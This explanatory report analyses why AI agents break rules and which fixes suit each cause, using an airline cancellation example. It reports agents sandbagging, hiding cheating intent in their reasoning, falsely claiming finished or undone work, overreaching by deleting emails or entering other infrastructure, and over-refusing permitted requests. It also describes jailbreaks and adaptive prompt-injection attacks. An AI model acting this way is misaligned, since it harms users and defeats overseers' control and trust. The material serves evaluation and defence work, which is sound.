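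A model's internal signals for "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" are partly separate, so comparing them might show why a guardrail failed. If the harm signal is missing, the model probably did not recognise the harm, which suggests a lack of ability or an unfamiliar input. If the harm signal is present but the refusal signal is weak, the model recognised the harm but something suppressed the refusal, as one would expect with competing objectives.

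Chua and colleagues measured both signals in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for three types of successful jailbreak. The table shows the pattern for Llama in a late layer, and Qwen's was similar.

| Jailbreak | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
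| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| Disguising the request as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

The persona jailbreak looks like suppression of the refusal signal, and the code jailbreak looks like a failure to recognise the request. The reworded requests fit neither description. The model answered them even though its refusal signal was present, so a signal at that point evidently does not guarantee a refusal.

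Investigators also can't tell from a missing harm signal whether there was an attack. The code jailbreak removes the signal by design, but an honest request in an unfamiliar format might do the same. Investigators would have to repeat the request in plain words. If the harm signal then appears, the original format had removed it. If the signal is still missing, the model does not recognise such requests in any form.

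The right-hand column further complicates the diagnosis because it shows that the model registered the content as harmful in all three cases, at least to some extent, by the time it was writing its answer. Chua and colleagues suggest that this recognition comes too late to change the course of the reply. They plotted each jailbreak at the point in the reply where its signals peaked, which makes a late signal easier to find.

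They also tested their explanation by training the models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, which should help most against jailbreaks that leave at least one signal in place. On Llama, the rewording jailbreak's success rate fell from 47% to 6%, but the code jailbreak's fell only from 35% to 29%. Ordinary refusal training on the same examples worked just as well against rewording, cutting the jailbreak's success rate to 4.7%, so the drop to 6% is weak evidence about the signals. The code jailbreak still worked after both kinds of training, and its success rate rose to 45.5% under the ordinary kind. This is better evidence that the model did not recognise those requests as harmful in the first place.

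The method has only been tried on open models, because it needs access to their internal states. Chua and colleagues found the same structure in five model families with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and in larger Llama and Qwen models. They did not test attackers who know about the two signals and try to manipulate them. The choice of layer also matters, because the directions are closely aligned in Llama's middle layers and separate only in later ones.

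These directions come from openly harmful requests. Cancelling a basic economy ticket is not harmful in that sense, so an airline would need to build a new direction from permitted and forbidden cancellations. Subtracting one set's average from the other's keeps every average difference between them, so if most of the permitted requests involved business class, the new direction might track the class of ticket instead of the rule.

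### Reading the cause from a transcript

Most investigators can't see a model's activations, but they can often read the agent's instructions, messages and tool calls. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used such records to re-examine 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often. Language models then read the transcripts and judged whether the benchmark had marked each result correctly, and the researchers checked the tasks by hand.

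Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer was inconsistent with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. On average, agents completed 20.8% of all tasks in all five runs, and 40.0% once Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty ones. Cao had earlier audited the policy in the newer τ²-bench and found seven disputed airline tasks, but looked only for passages that could reasonably be read in more than one way.

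The transcripts also showed which agents gave in to pressure. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same benchmark score, which is the share of tasks completed reliably, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into a violation roughly four times as often.

Three studies assigned a cause to each failure they examined. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models through simulated work tasks while another model pressed them to overstep, and examined 170 of the episodes that a judge had marked unsafe. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) hid attacks in "skills", reusable packages of instructions and files for agents, and examined 136 attacks that had worked. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 547 safety failures that users of coding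 assistants had reported on GitHub, none of which involved an attack on the assistant.

| Study | Leading causes | Agreement between labellers | What the researchers reran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Weak reasoning about authority (48), giving in to pressure (40), misreading the context (29), ignoring consequences (26) | 80% on whether an episode was unsafe, no figure for causes | Scenarios with a warning, or with more turns |
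| Jin and colleagues | Skipping a check (78), misjudging what to trust (57) | One language model chose all the labels | Attacks without their supporting files |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Hallucination (136) | Near-perfect on two small samples | Nothing |

The causes in Jia and colleagues' list overlap. In one episode, an agent preparing a status update for a building permit looked up the inspection records, which showed that a fire-safety reinspection was still pending. Under pressure to keep things moving, it reported that it had found no discrepancy and finalised the permit. The transcript shows that the agent received the facts, but not whether it misread them, lost track of them or gave in to the pressure. A labeller could reasonably choose any of these causes.

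In their human check, pairs of people judged the simpler question of whether an episode was safe or unsafe, and agreed on 80% of 160 episodes. Close to half of the episodes in the full experiment were unsafe, and at that rate two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. People would probably agree less often on the cause of an unsafe episode.

Jia and colleagues reran scenarios with one change, though not to test the labels on those 170 episodes. They ran every scenario both with an instruction that trusted the agent to work independently and with one that strictly warned it against overstepping. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most models, but helped less when the danger came from misleading information or long tasks. They also reran 180 scenarios with a limit of ten turns instead of four, and the share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. The published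 percentages imply 11 more unsafe episodes, six of them among the 35 scenarios designed to test whether small errors build up over long tasks. Length therefore seems to matter for that type of failure, but the rerun can't show why any particular agent failed.

*SkillSafetyBench* used GPT-5.5 to label the causes of agents' failures, including GPT-5.5's own. It attributed 66% of its own failures to misjudging what to trust or what was relevant, and 95% of Claude Opus 4.6's to skipping a check. The two agents may have failed differently, but GPT-5.5 may also have labelled its own transcripts differently from another model's. The categories are also hard to separate, since an agent that relies on a tampered file without checking it has both misjudged the file and skipped a check. A program checked that each label cited evidence from the transcript, and GPT-5.5 redid any that didn't. Readers can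 therefore trace each label to its evidence, but the label may still be wrong.

Jin and colleagues ran a better test of another set of labels, which sorted attacks by what the supporting files contributed. They removed those files from 60 cases and ran the agent again. In the 20 cases where they had labeled the files essential, successful attacks fell from an average of 11.3 to one. In the 15 cases where the files were supposed to make the attack more convincing, successful attacks barely changed, going from an average of 7.7 to eight. The rerun supports the "essential" label but not the "more convincing" one, although 15 cases run once without the files is a small sample.

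Al Hasan and Biswas have the best evidence that annotators agree on labels. After training together on 100 reports, two annotators independently labelled 30 and 39 more, and their agreement with the first author had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 and 1.00. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect. But people can agree on a label that doesn't identify the cause. For example, Al Hasan and Biswas traced 136 incidents, or 24.9%, to hallucination, meaning the model produced something false. The model might have done so because it lacked the ability, because the software library was unfamiliar, or because it was trying to present an unfinished task as finished.

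In one report, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without changing any existing code. The model changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. The model then said it had undone the change when it had not. It is hard to tell whether it forgot the instruction, failed to see that a configuration file counted as existing code, or put finishing the task ahead of the instruction. Al Hasan and Biswas note that public reports often leave out the exact prompts, so outsiders cannot rerun those cases. The reports also come only from users who noticed a problem and described it, so the 24.9% share of reports may differ a lot from the share of all failures.

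Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking an automatic labeller against human labels on transcripts that weren't used to write the labelling guide. They also recommend making no causal claims without an experiment. By that standard, the counts in the table are useful for identifying possible causes, but they are not yet good estimates of how often each cause occurs.

### Asking the model why

Investigators can also ask the agent to explain its actions. But the agent generates that explanation afterwards, from the same transcript the investigators can read, so it may be no more than a plausible guess.

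Agents do not reliably report even what they did. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had their own email accounts, a chat server and control of a virtual computer. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 86 incidents in which a coding assistant claimed, without evidence, to have done or investigated something. They call this pattern in the output "deception" but make no claim about intent.

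The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence. Kirgis and colleagues point out that intentions often show up there before any action reveals them. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should answer physics questions wrongly because too good a score would be penalised. A wrong answer alone would have looked like a lack of ability.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training by the reasoning alone would have overestimated how much the model's behaviour had improved. Google gives this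 as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI researchers had earlier produced a similar effect on purpose. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on programming tasks, and it learned to keep cheating while hiding its intent.

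An admission is therefore stronger evidence for goal conflict than silence is against it. If the airline's agent writes that the customer is upset and deserves an exception, that is good evidence of goal conflict. Goal conflict is still possible without such a remark, especially if the developer's training discouraged the model from making one.

### Replaying a case with one change

A replay can test a suspected cause directly. Investigators restore the model, its instructions, the conversation and the data to their state just before the violation, change one thing, and let the agent continue. They also need replays with nothing changed, because results vary from run to run. Suppose 12 of 20 unchanged replays end in a violation, but only 3 of 20 do when the agent gets a clearer rule. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.008).

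To diagnose a failure, investigators need the exact text the model received at each step, the model's version and settings, and the results its tools returned. Public accounts rarely include all of this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The catalogue notes that the published material on a case is often very limited. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, but no agent in any of the 44 took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs. Companies and testers that kept those logs should therefore be able to investigate further.

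The catalogue can't show how common each cause is. It covers only agents that acted deliberately, so it leaves out those that misunderstood. METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, so their number may reflect Anthropic's openness as much as its models' behaviour.

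Some incidents outside the catalogue look more like memory failures. In February 2026 an agent deleted emails from its user's inbox, apparently after an instruction that should have stopped it had dropped out of its context, the text available to a model at a given moment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's messages, files and other tools. Shapira and colleagues, who used the same program, report that it puts the files with the agent's standing instructions into the context on every turn. It compresses long conversations, but first prompts the agent to save anything important. An instruction given only in conversation could be lost if the agent doesn't save it and the compressed version leaves it out.

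If that is what happened, this was a capability failure, because the agent could not retain the instruction, although the fault lay partly in the software around the model. The main alternative is goal conflict, in which the agent still had the instruction but prioritized clearing the inbox. The most useful record would be the exact text the model received just before the first deletion, which would show whether the instruction was still there. An apology from the agent would prove little, because the user's complaint would have put the instruction back into the context.

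Even if the instruction was missing, the agent might have ignored it had it been there. Investigators could test this by replaying the case with the instruction restored in its original place in the conversation. Adding it at the end would be a less clean test because it would also act as a fresh reminder. If the agent's deletions stop only when the instruction is restored, its loss caused them.

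An agent in *Agents of Chaos* had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client entirely during a conflict presented as a matter of confidentiality. It did not properly check that the sensitive information was gone. A lack of ability fits best here too, but this agent lacked a tool and the judgement to ask for help. Shapira and colleagues think their agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. Pressure may also have contributed, since the participating researchers had been encouraged to try to break the agents.

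To settle this, investigators would need the messages leading up to the decision, the list of tools the agent had, and its standing instructions. If no instruction forbade disabling the client, the agent made a bad decision but broke no stated rule. Investigators could then replay the case with a tool for deleting single emails. If the agent deletes only the sensitive email, the missing tool was a cause. If it still disables the client, they could remove the tool and tone down the messages to see whether the pressure was responsible.

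The same study found agents vulnerable to people who posed as their owners. This looks like adversarial exploitation, because the impostor chooses a false identity to gain the owner's authority. But some agents also obeyed people who were openly not their owners, so the disguise may not always have been necessary. Investigators would need to know which account sent the message and what the agent could see of that account. If the software showed only a display name, which anyone could copy, a more capable model might have done no better. Investigators could also replay the incident with the same person making the same request under their own name. If the agent refuses, the false identity caused the violation. If it complies just as often, the impersonation made no difference, because the agent wasn't checking who had authority over it.

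## Which fix suits which cause?

Once an airline knows why its agent cancelled a ticket against policy, it can choose a fix. Most fixes address one cause and do little about the others, and some create new failures.

### When the agent could not follow the rule

An agent that misreads a policy may only need a clearer policy. If a policy has two defensible readings, a better model won't help, because it would still have to guess. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini always complied once the instructions specified which of them took priority.

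Operators can also reduce the number of people and systems whose instructions the agent has to rank. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% of tasks right on a benchmark with up to 12 levels of authority. GPT-5.4 got 39.5%, although it scores above 99% on tests with only two levels.

If the agent lost track of the rule in a long conversation, the software can repeat it just before the agent acts. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini by restating the operator's instructions after the user's text. The model followed them more reliably, but its other abilities declined slightly. A version they had already trained to put the operator first gained little from such additions, and some made it worse.

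Reminders help much less against an attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two defences that emphasise the user's real task, one by repeating it and the other by marking which text to trust. Attacks from a standard set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. An airline that thought its agent was forgetting its instructions, when customers were in fact lying to it, could therefore add a reminder, get an excellent test result and remain almost unprotected.

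A stronger model is the obvious fix for a lack of ability, and swapping one in also tests whether that was the cause. It is a poor choice for goal conflict, because the agents that finished the most tasks in AuthorizationBench did not overstep any less than the others.

### When the input was unfamiliar

The usual fix is to train on a wider range of examples, but developers have to know which examples are missing. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the data used to teach an instruction hierarchy, a ranking in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a web page or tool result.

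They divided tasks into goals, such as summarising a paper, and constraints, such as using three bullet points. Two existing training sets, from OpenAI and NVIDIA, had constraints that clashed with goals or with other constraints, but no goals that clashed with each other. Chen and colleagues generated 9,544 examples of the missing kind. In each, the operator's message asks the model to transform the user's text in some way, and the user's message asks it to transform the operator's text instead. They trained two small open models on these artificial puzzles and tested them on more realistic conflicts, using this measure:

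conflict resistance = score with a conflicting instruction / score without one

If a model completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% when a lower-ranking instruction interferes, its conflict resistance is 75%. Dividing by the normal score separates obedience to the hierarchy from general ability. Average resistance rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. Adding the new examples to part of NVIDIA's set raised it by 18.0 and 10.5 points over that part alone, so the models learned something from the new examples that they had not learned from NVIDIA's. Average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points.

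Chen and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to the trained models. In a few cases, a model did better with a conflict than without one, which put its resistance above 100%. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of overtraining on conflicts and suggest mixing in ordinary examples.

No training set covers everything, so a system can also pass doubtful cases to a person. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. A language model sorted 120 software tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete files, so that a program could apply the user's rules to them. In simulated bans on each category, the system let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Asking the user whenever the model reported low confidence cut the share wrongly let through to 11% but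 raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

The gain was small because the model reported low confidence for only three of the 120 tools. Repeating the classification might find more doubtful tools. When Yan ran it ten times on ten difficult tools, the action labels for five of them changed between runs, while ten clear tools got the same labels every time. Neither check would catch a tool that the model misclassifies in the same way on every run with high confidence.

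### When the agent put its task first

Training on an instruction hierarchy also suits goal conflict, because it teaches the model which instruction to follow when two conflict. In the version that Guo and colleagues used, the model starts with every possible response and goes through the instructions from highest rank to lowest. Each instruction narrows the choice, but the model ignores any instruction that would leave no acceptable response. The airline's policy rules out cancelling the customer's ticket, so the model ignores her request however often she repeats it.

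After this training, GPT-5-Mini followed written safety rules more closely in realistic conversations. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model stayed about as helpful. The training set included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure. When the researchers left these requests out, the average helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

This is only indirect evidence about goal conflict, because in many of the tests someone was pressing the model to break a rule. A more direct test, run before and after training, would give the model office tasks that it can finish only by breaking a rule. A hierarchy also can't settle a conflict between two instructions of equal rank, as in the original shutdown experiment.

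An agent may also misjudge who has authority. Chen and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an evaluation. Hugging Face hosts AI models, and the agents were looking for information that might help with their tasks. Some had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override their security instructions.

Another option is to make the agent ask before it acts. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, but the simulated user always refused forbidden actions, and real people are less strict. In August 2026 Yan had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a scripted assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

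One group approved or denied every action. A second group had a model that allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the group, including all seven that overstepped. A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | People | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
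|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 60% | 40% |
| A model first, then the user | 44 | 54% | 46% |
| The user's standing rules | 35 | 40% | 67% |

The standing rules protected people least. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action. The 14.5-point gap with the second group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

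People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most requests. Users had approved 133 of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead. The 67% approval rate is somewhat inflated because people who chose "never" for a category no longer saw those requests. Counting every action they weren't asked about as a refusal lowers the rate to 54% (133 of 245), which is still higher than in the other groups. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but after accounting for the time spent setting them, the total time saved was too small to be sure of.

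The study used a simulation with no real money at stake, and Yan assigned later recruits only to the standing-rules group, so the comparison was not fully randomised. It also counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not the user objected, and some people may have wanted the lounge pass. Still, asking is a weak safeguard if people approve 40% to 67% of the actions it is meant to stop. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered.

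### When someone attacked the agent

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including special instructions, extra training and filters. The reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of these defences. Once the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, success rates exceeded 90% for most of them. On a smaller set of scenarios, automated search succeeded on 69%, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded on all of them.

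The attackers had plenty of computing power and could see each filter's scores when attacking it. The results therefore show that working attacks exist, but they don't measure how often an ordinary criminal would find one. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

Testing a defence on a fixed set of attacks can mislead because defenders already know those attacks. Developers often train a defence on published attacks and then test it on similar ones. Suppose a defence stops nine known kinds of attack completely and a tenth, unknown kind not at all. No attack succeeds in tests on the nine, but an attacker who finds the tenth can use it every time. The defence may have improved security only against familiar input, like the filters that recognised a well-known jailbreak template but missed a reworded version. Holding back whole families of attacks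 from training gives a better estimate of security, and letting attackers respond to the defence gives a better one still.

Recent models do much better on some tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the 129 scenarios were independent, the true success rate on similar ones could still be as high as about 2.3%, and the result is weak evidence about new kinds of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted injections in direct messages well but was more vulnerable when they arrived through tools.

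The strongest case for training comes from developers who let the attacks adapt during training. Before each training step, Guo and colleagues had another model write attacks, see how the current version of GPT-5-Mini responded, and revise the attacks. A Python program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had kept to the operator's rule, which left it less room to win by fooling a judge. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the trained model, usually with a $510 bounty per challenge, split among those who succeeded.

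| Target | Average attempts per person and challenge | Attackers who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| After hierarchy training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% |

People tried harder against the trained model and succeeded about a third as often. This is good evidence that the training helps against new attacks, but the challenges used the same types of task as the training. On other tests, which used different tasks but fixed attacks, the gains ranged from none to 56 percentage points. The largest gain was on an internal set of prompt injections, where the trained model resisted every attack. On a public test, resistance rose only from 88% to 91%.

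When the researchers trained a new attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate still climbed steadily, though more slowly with the monitor in place. The protection also made the model slightly worse in ordinary use, lowering its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model from 71% to 66%.

### What cruder defence training can break

Other ways of training against injection have done much more damage. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on small open models. They put two unrelated, harmless questions in one prompt. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 4% of the second without StruQ. Attacks in the training data tended to appear late in the prompt, so the model had apparently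 learned to treat whatever came last as an attack. A single word common in attacks could also raise false refusals by up to 50%, and accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell by up to 40%.

The damage can start before an agent reads any outside text. *The Autonomy Tax* tested the same two methods, and a newer one, Meta SecAlign, on 97 harmless tasks. A first step counted as a failure if the agent refused or produced an unusable command.

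| Model | Defence training | Failed at first step | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% |

The earlier first-step failure rates of 47% to 77% therefore come from two older methods on two small models. Llama with StruQ recovered from most of its bad first steps and completed nearly as many tasks as before, whereas Mistral with SecAlign completed almost none. Meta SecAlign barely hurt performance on ordinary work, so injection training doesn't have to make an agent much less capable. But it did not make the agent secure, since Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against it from 2% on a fixed test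 to 96%.

Li and Zhao also cite the same study as saying that a defended model carried out an account deletion 78% of the time. The original paper describes a single deletion request, which contained none of the usual warning words. The untrained Llama 3 refused it and the StruQ version obeyed. The 78% is the share of all attacks in that category that got past the StruQ version, compared with 22% for the untrained model. Even that comparison overstates the harm, because the researchers picked 160 of the 289 attacks in the set for being ones that an untrained model refused and a trained one obeyed.

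A broader set of 500 attacks gives a fairer comparison. Llama 3.1 refused 79.6% of them without defence training and 68.0% with Meta SecAlign. The trained model also refused 79.6% when the researchers marked the attack text as untrusted, which is how the method is meant to work.

A wrong diagnosis can therefore do more harm than the original fault. Suppose the airline's agent wrongly cancels 100 tickets a month, 80 because it misreads the policy and 20 because customers lie. The airline blames attackers and pays for training that halves the number of successful lies, which still leaves 90 wrongful cancellations. If the training also makes the agent fail in an additional 1 in 50 of its 50,000 conversations each month, 1,000 honest customers get no help.

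### Does the limit belong outside the model?

Li and Zhao argue that training is the wrong tool for limiting an agent's actions. When a chatbot writes something harmful, the harm is in the text, so a model can learn from labelled examples to avoid writing it. When an agent deletes an account, the same command may be harmless or disastrous. The action is within bounds only if

authority the action uses ⊆ authority the user granted

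The command doesn't show what permissions the user granted, or whether the idea for it came from the user or a planted instruction. Li and Zhao say that the model's input also lacks this information, so training can only teach the model surface signs of danger, such as suspicious words. They conclude that a separate program should hold the list of granted permissions, check each action against it, and allow the action, narrow it or refer it to a person. The model would then no longer need defence training that damages its abilities.

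The claim about the command is sound, but the claim about the input is often false. The airline's agent has the cancellation policy in its instructions, and the agents in Unfinished-Bench rarely broke a rule that the user had stated. Li and Zhao also cite tests in which agents chose more powerful tools than they needed, partly because those tools require fewer details. Telling an agent about its permissions might not change a choice made for convenience.

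Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SudoBench*, tested what happens when the model receives the missing information. They first examined four related open-source programs for running agents, including OpenClaw, and found that none gave the model information about what the user was allowed to do. Li and Zhao's premise holds for those programs, but only because of how developers built them.

The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the agent should carry it out in one and refuse in the other. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a list of client contacts. The memo comes from a verified colleague in one scenario and an unverified outsider in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so refusing everything scores zero.

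With no information about sources or permissions, ten models passed 5.8% of pairs on average. Those passes were luck, because the models had no way to tell the two halves of a pair apart. When the software labelled each document's source and listed the user's permissions, they passed 49%, so models can evidently use a statement of authority when they get one. Training them harder without supplying that information would have been another wasteful misdiagnosis.

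The same experiment also supports outside enforcement. Siu and colleagues calculated that a perfect outside program blocking every unauthorised action would raise the pass rate from 49% to 63%. The rate could go no higher because such a program can't make a model act, and the models failed to carry out 37% of the requests they were authorised to fulfil. When the models gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive.

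Giving models more information can also make them do worse. On the pairs where only the document's source changed, six of the ten models did worse with both the source label and the permissions list than with the label alone. Attackers can also forge labels inside the text. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes research in which models treated planted text as coming from a trusted source because it sounded like one. The software therefore has to attach the labels itself, and the model has to learn to ignore imitations.

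A list of permissions also can't show who prompted an action. The user may be allowed to email the client list, and the agent may be allowed to do it for them, even if an outsider's memo prompted the email. Stopping that requires software that tracks which text led to which action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that filtering malicious text and limiting authority each deal with only part of the problem.

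### Limits that work whatever the cause

Restricted permissions are a good first fix when the diagnosis is uncertain, because they can block a bad action whatever caused it. If the airline's booking software refuses to cancel ineligible tickets, the agent can't cancel one, whether it misread the policy, misunderstood a request in Zulu, gave in to an upset customer or believed a lie about the fare. But the software can only check facts in its records, such as the ticket class and time of booking, so it can't tell whether a customer who makes an insurance claim was really ill.

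Someone also has to turn the rule into code, which is feasible for a cancellation policy but hard for an instruction like "tidy my inbox". Using a language model to interpret such instructions brings back the original problem. Yan's tool classifier, for example, missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Strict limits also block exceptions that a sensible employee would make, and an agent that needs approval for every unusual case saves people less work.

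Making actions reversible avoids some of these drawbacks. The airline could hold each cancellation for an hour before releasing the seat, and an email agent could move messages to a bin instead of deleting them. The agent can then act without asking, and a person can undo its mistakes. However, the airline can't resell the seat during that hour, and someone has to notice the mistake in time. Some actions can't be undone, such as emailing a client list to an outsider or reading someone's private messages, so they need limits that apply before the agent acts.

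## How should the cause change the bar for deployment?

Even after fixing what it can, the airline has to decide whether its agent is safe enough to use. For failures that happen without an attacker, through lack of ability, unfamiliar input or conflicting goals, it can set a limit on expected harm. An expected-harm limit works badly for attacks, because the violation rate depends on what attackers choose to send. For attacks, the airline needs a limit on what a determined person can obtain with a given amount of time, skill and money.

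### Accidents: a limit on expected harm

The calculation for accidents is simple:

expected harm = violation rate × number of uses × average harm per violation

If the agent wrongly cancels a ticket in 0.2% of its 50,000 monthly conversations, and each mistake costs $300 to fix, the airline loses about $30,000 a month. If it is willing to lose only $15,000, the violation rate has to stay below 0.1%.

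Suppose the airline tests 3,000 representative conversations and finds no violations. The true rate could still be above zero. With a violation rate of p and n independent tests, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 tests produce no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.1% with 95% confidence, meaning that a higher rate would produce no violations less than one time in 20. One violation would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

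The airline's clean result is therefore consistent with up to 50 wrongful cancellations a month, which just meets its target. The same result would be much less reassuring for a system that takes a million actions a day, because it would be consistent with up to 1,000 violations a day. The true number may be far lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that. Ruling out more than one violation a day would take three million clean tests.

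Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a system is safe enough when one failure could be catastrophic. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites the design target for commercial aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take three billion flight-hours without a catastrophe. Aircraft engineers instead rely largely on redundancy and analysis of how parts fail. Navaie does not propose the same number for AI, because developers lack comparable failure records and a stable list of ways the system can fail.

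Operators of AI systems can use redundancy too. If an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of cases and a separate check misses 0.1% of violations, only one case in a million results in an undetected violation. But this is true only if the two fail independently, and a message in an unfamiliar language might cause both to fail.

The rule of three also requires the tests to be independent. If the agent always does the same thing in the same case, running 300 cases ten times each gives an upper limit of 1%, ten times the 0.1% limit from 3,000 independent tests.

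A wrong mix of tests can do as much damage. Suppose 1% of real conversations are in languages that the tests left out, and the agent breaks the rule in 20% of those. Those conversations alone produce an overall violation rate of 0.2%, twice the supposed upper limit, and more tests in English would never reveal these violations. The airline could test each language separately, but it would need about 300 tests in each, with no violations, to bring the upper limit for that language down to 1%.

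Goal conflict makes the failure rate harder to measure, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in use. Even a perfectly representative set of requests would then give too low a rate.

### Attacks: a limit on what a person can get

Suppose one request in a million makes the airline's agent cancel any ticket. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 0.3% chance of including it, and ordinary customers would hardly ever send it. An attacker who finds it can send it every time, so its rate in ordinary use hardly matters. A redundant check also helps less, because the attacker can look for a request that gets past both the agent and the check.

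Such people exist, but they are rare. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and attempts at biological misuse. A sample of ordinary conversations would include very few of them, and the report covers only operations that Anthropic detected.

For the airline, the effort an attack takes matters at least as much as its success rate. If a false story has a 5% chance of winning a $400 refund, each attempt is worth $20 on average, and many dishonest customers would spend five minutes on that. The airline can make the attack much less attractive, without making the agent harder to fool, by locking a booking after two refused requests. A customer then has about a 10% chance in total before having to stop.

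Finding a trick can also take much longer than copying it. One person might need 100 hours to find a story that always works, and the next thousand people might need five minutes each to reuse it. Measuring the time to the first success would therefore overstate the airline's protection unless the airline could detect and block the trick quickly.

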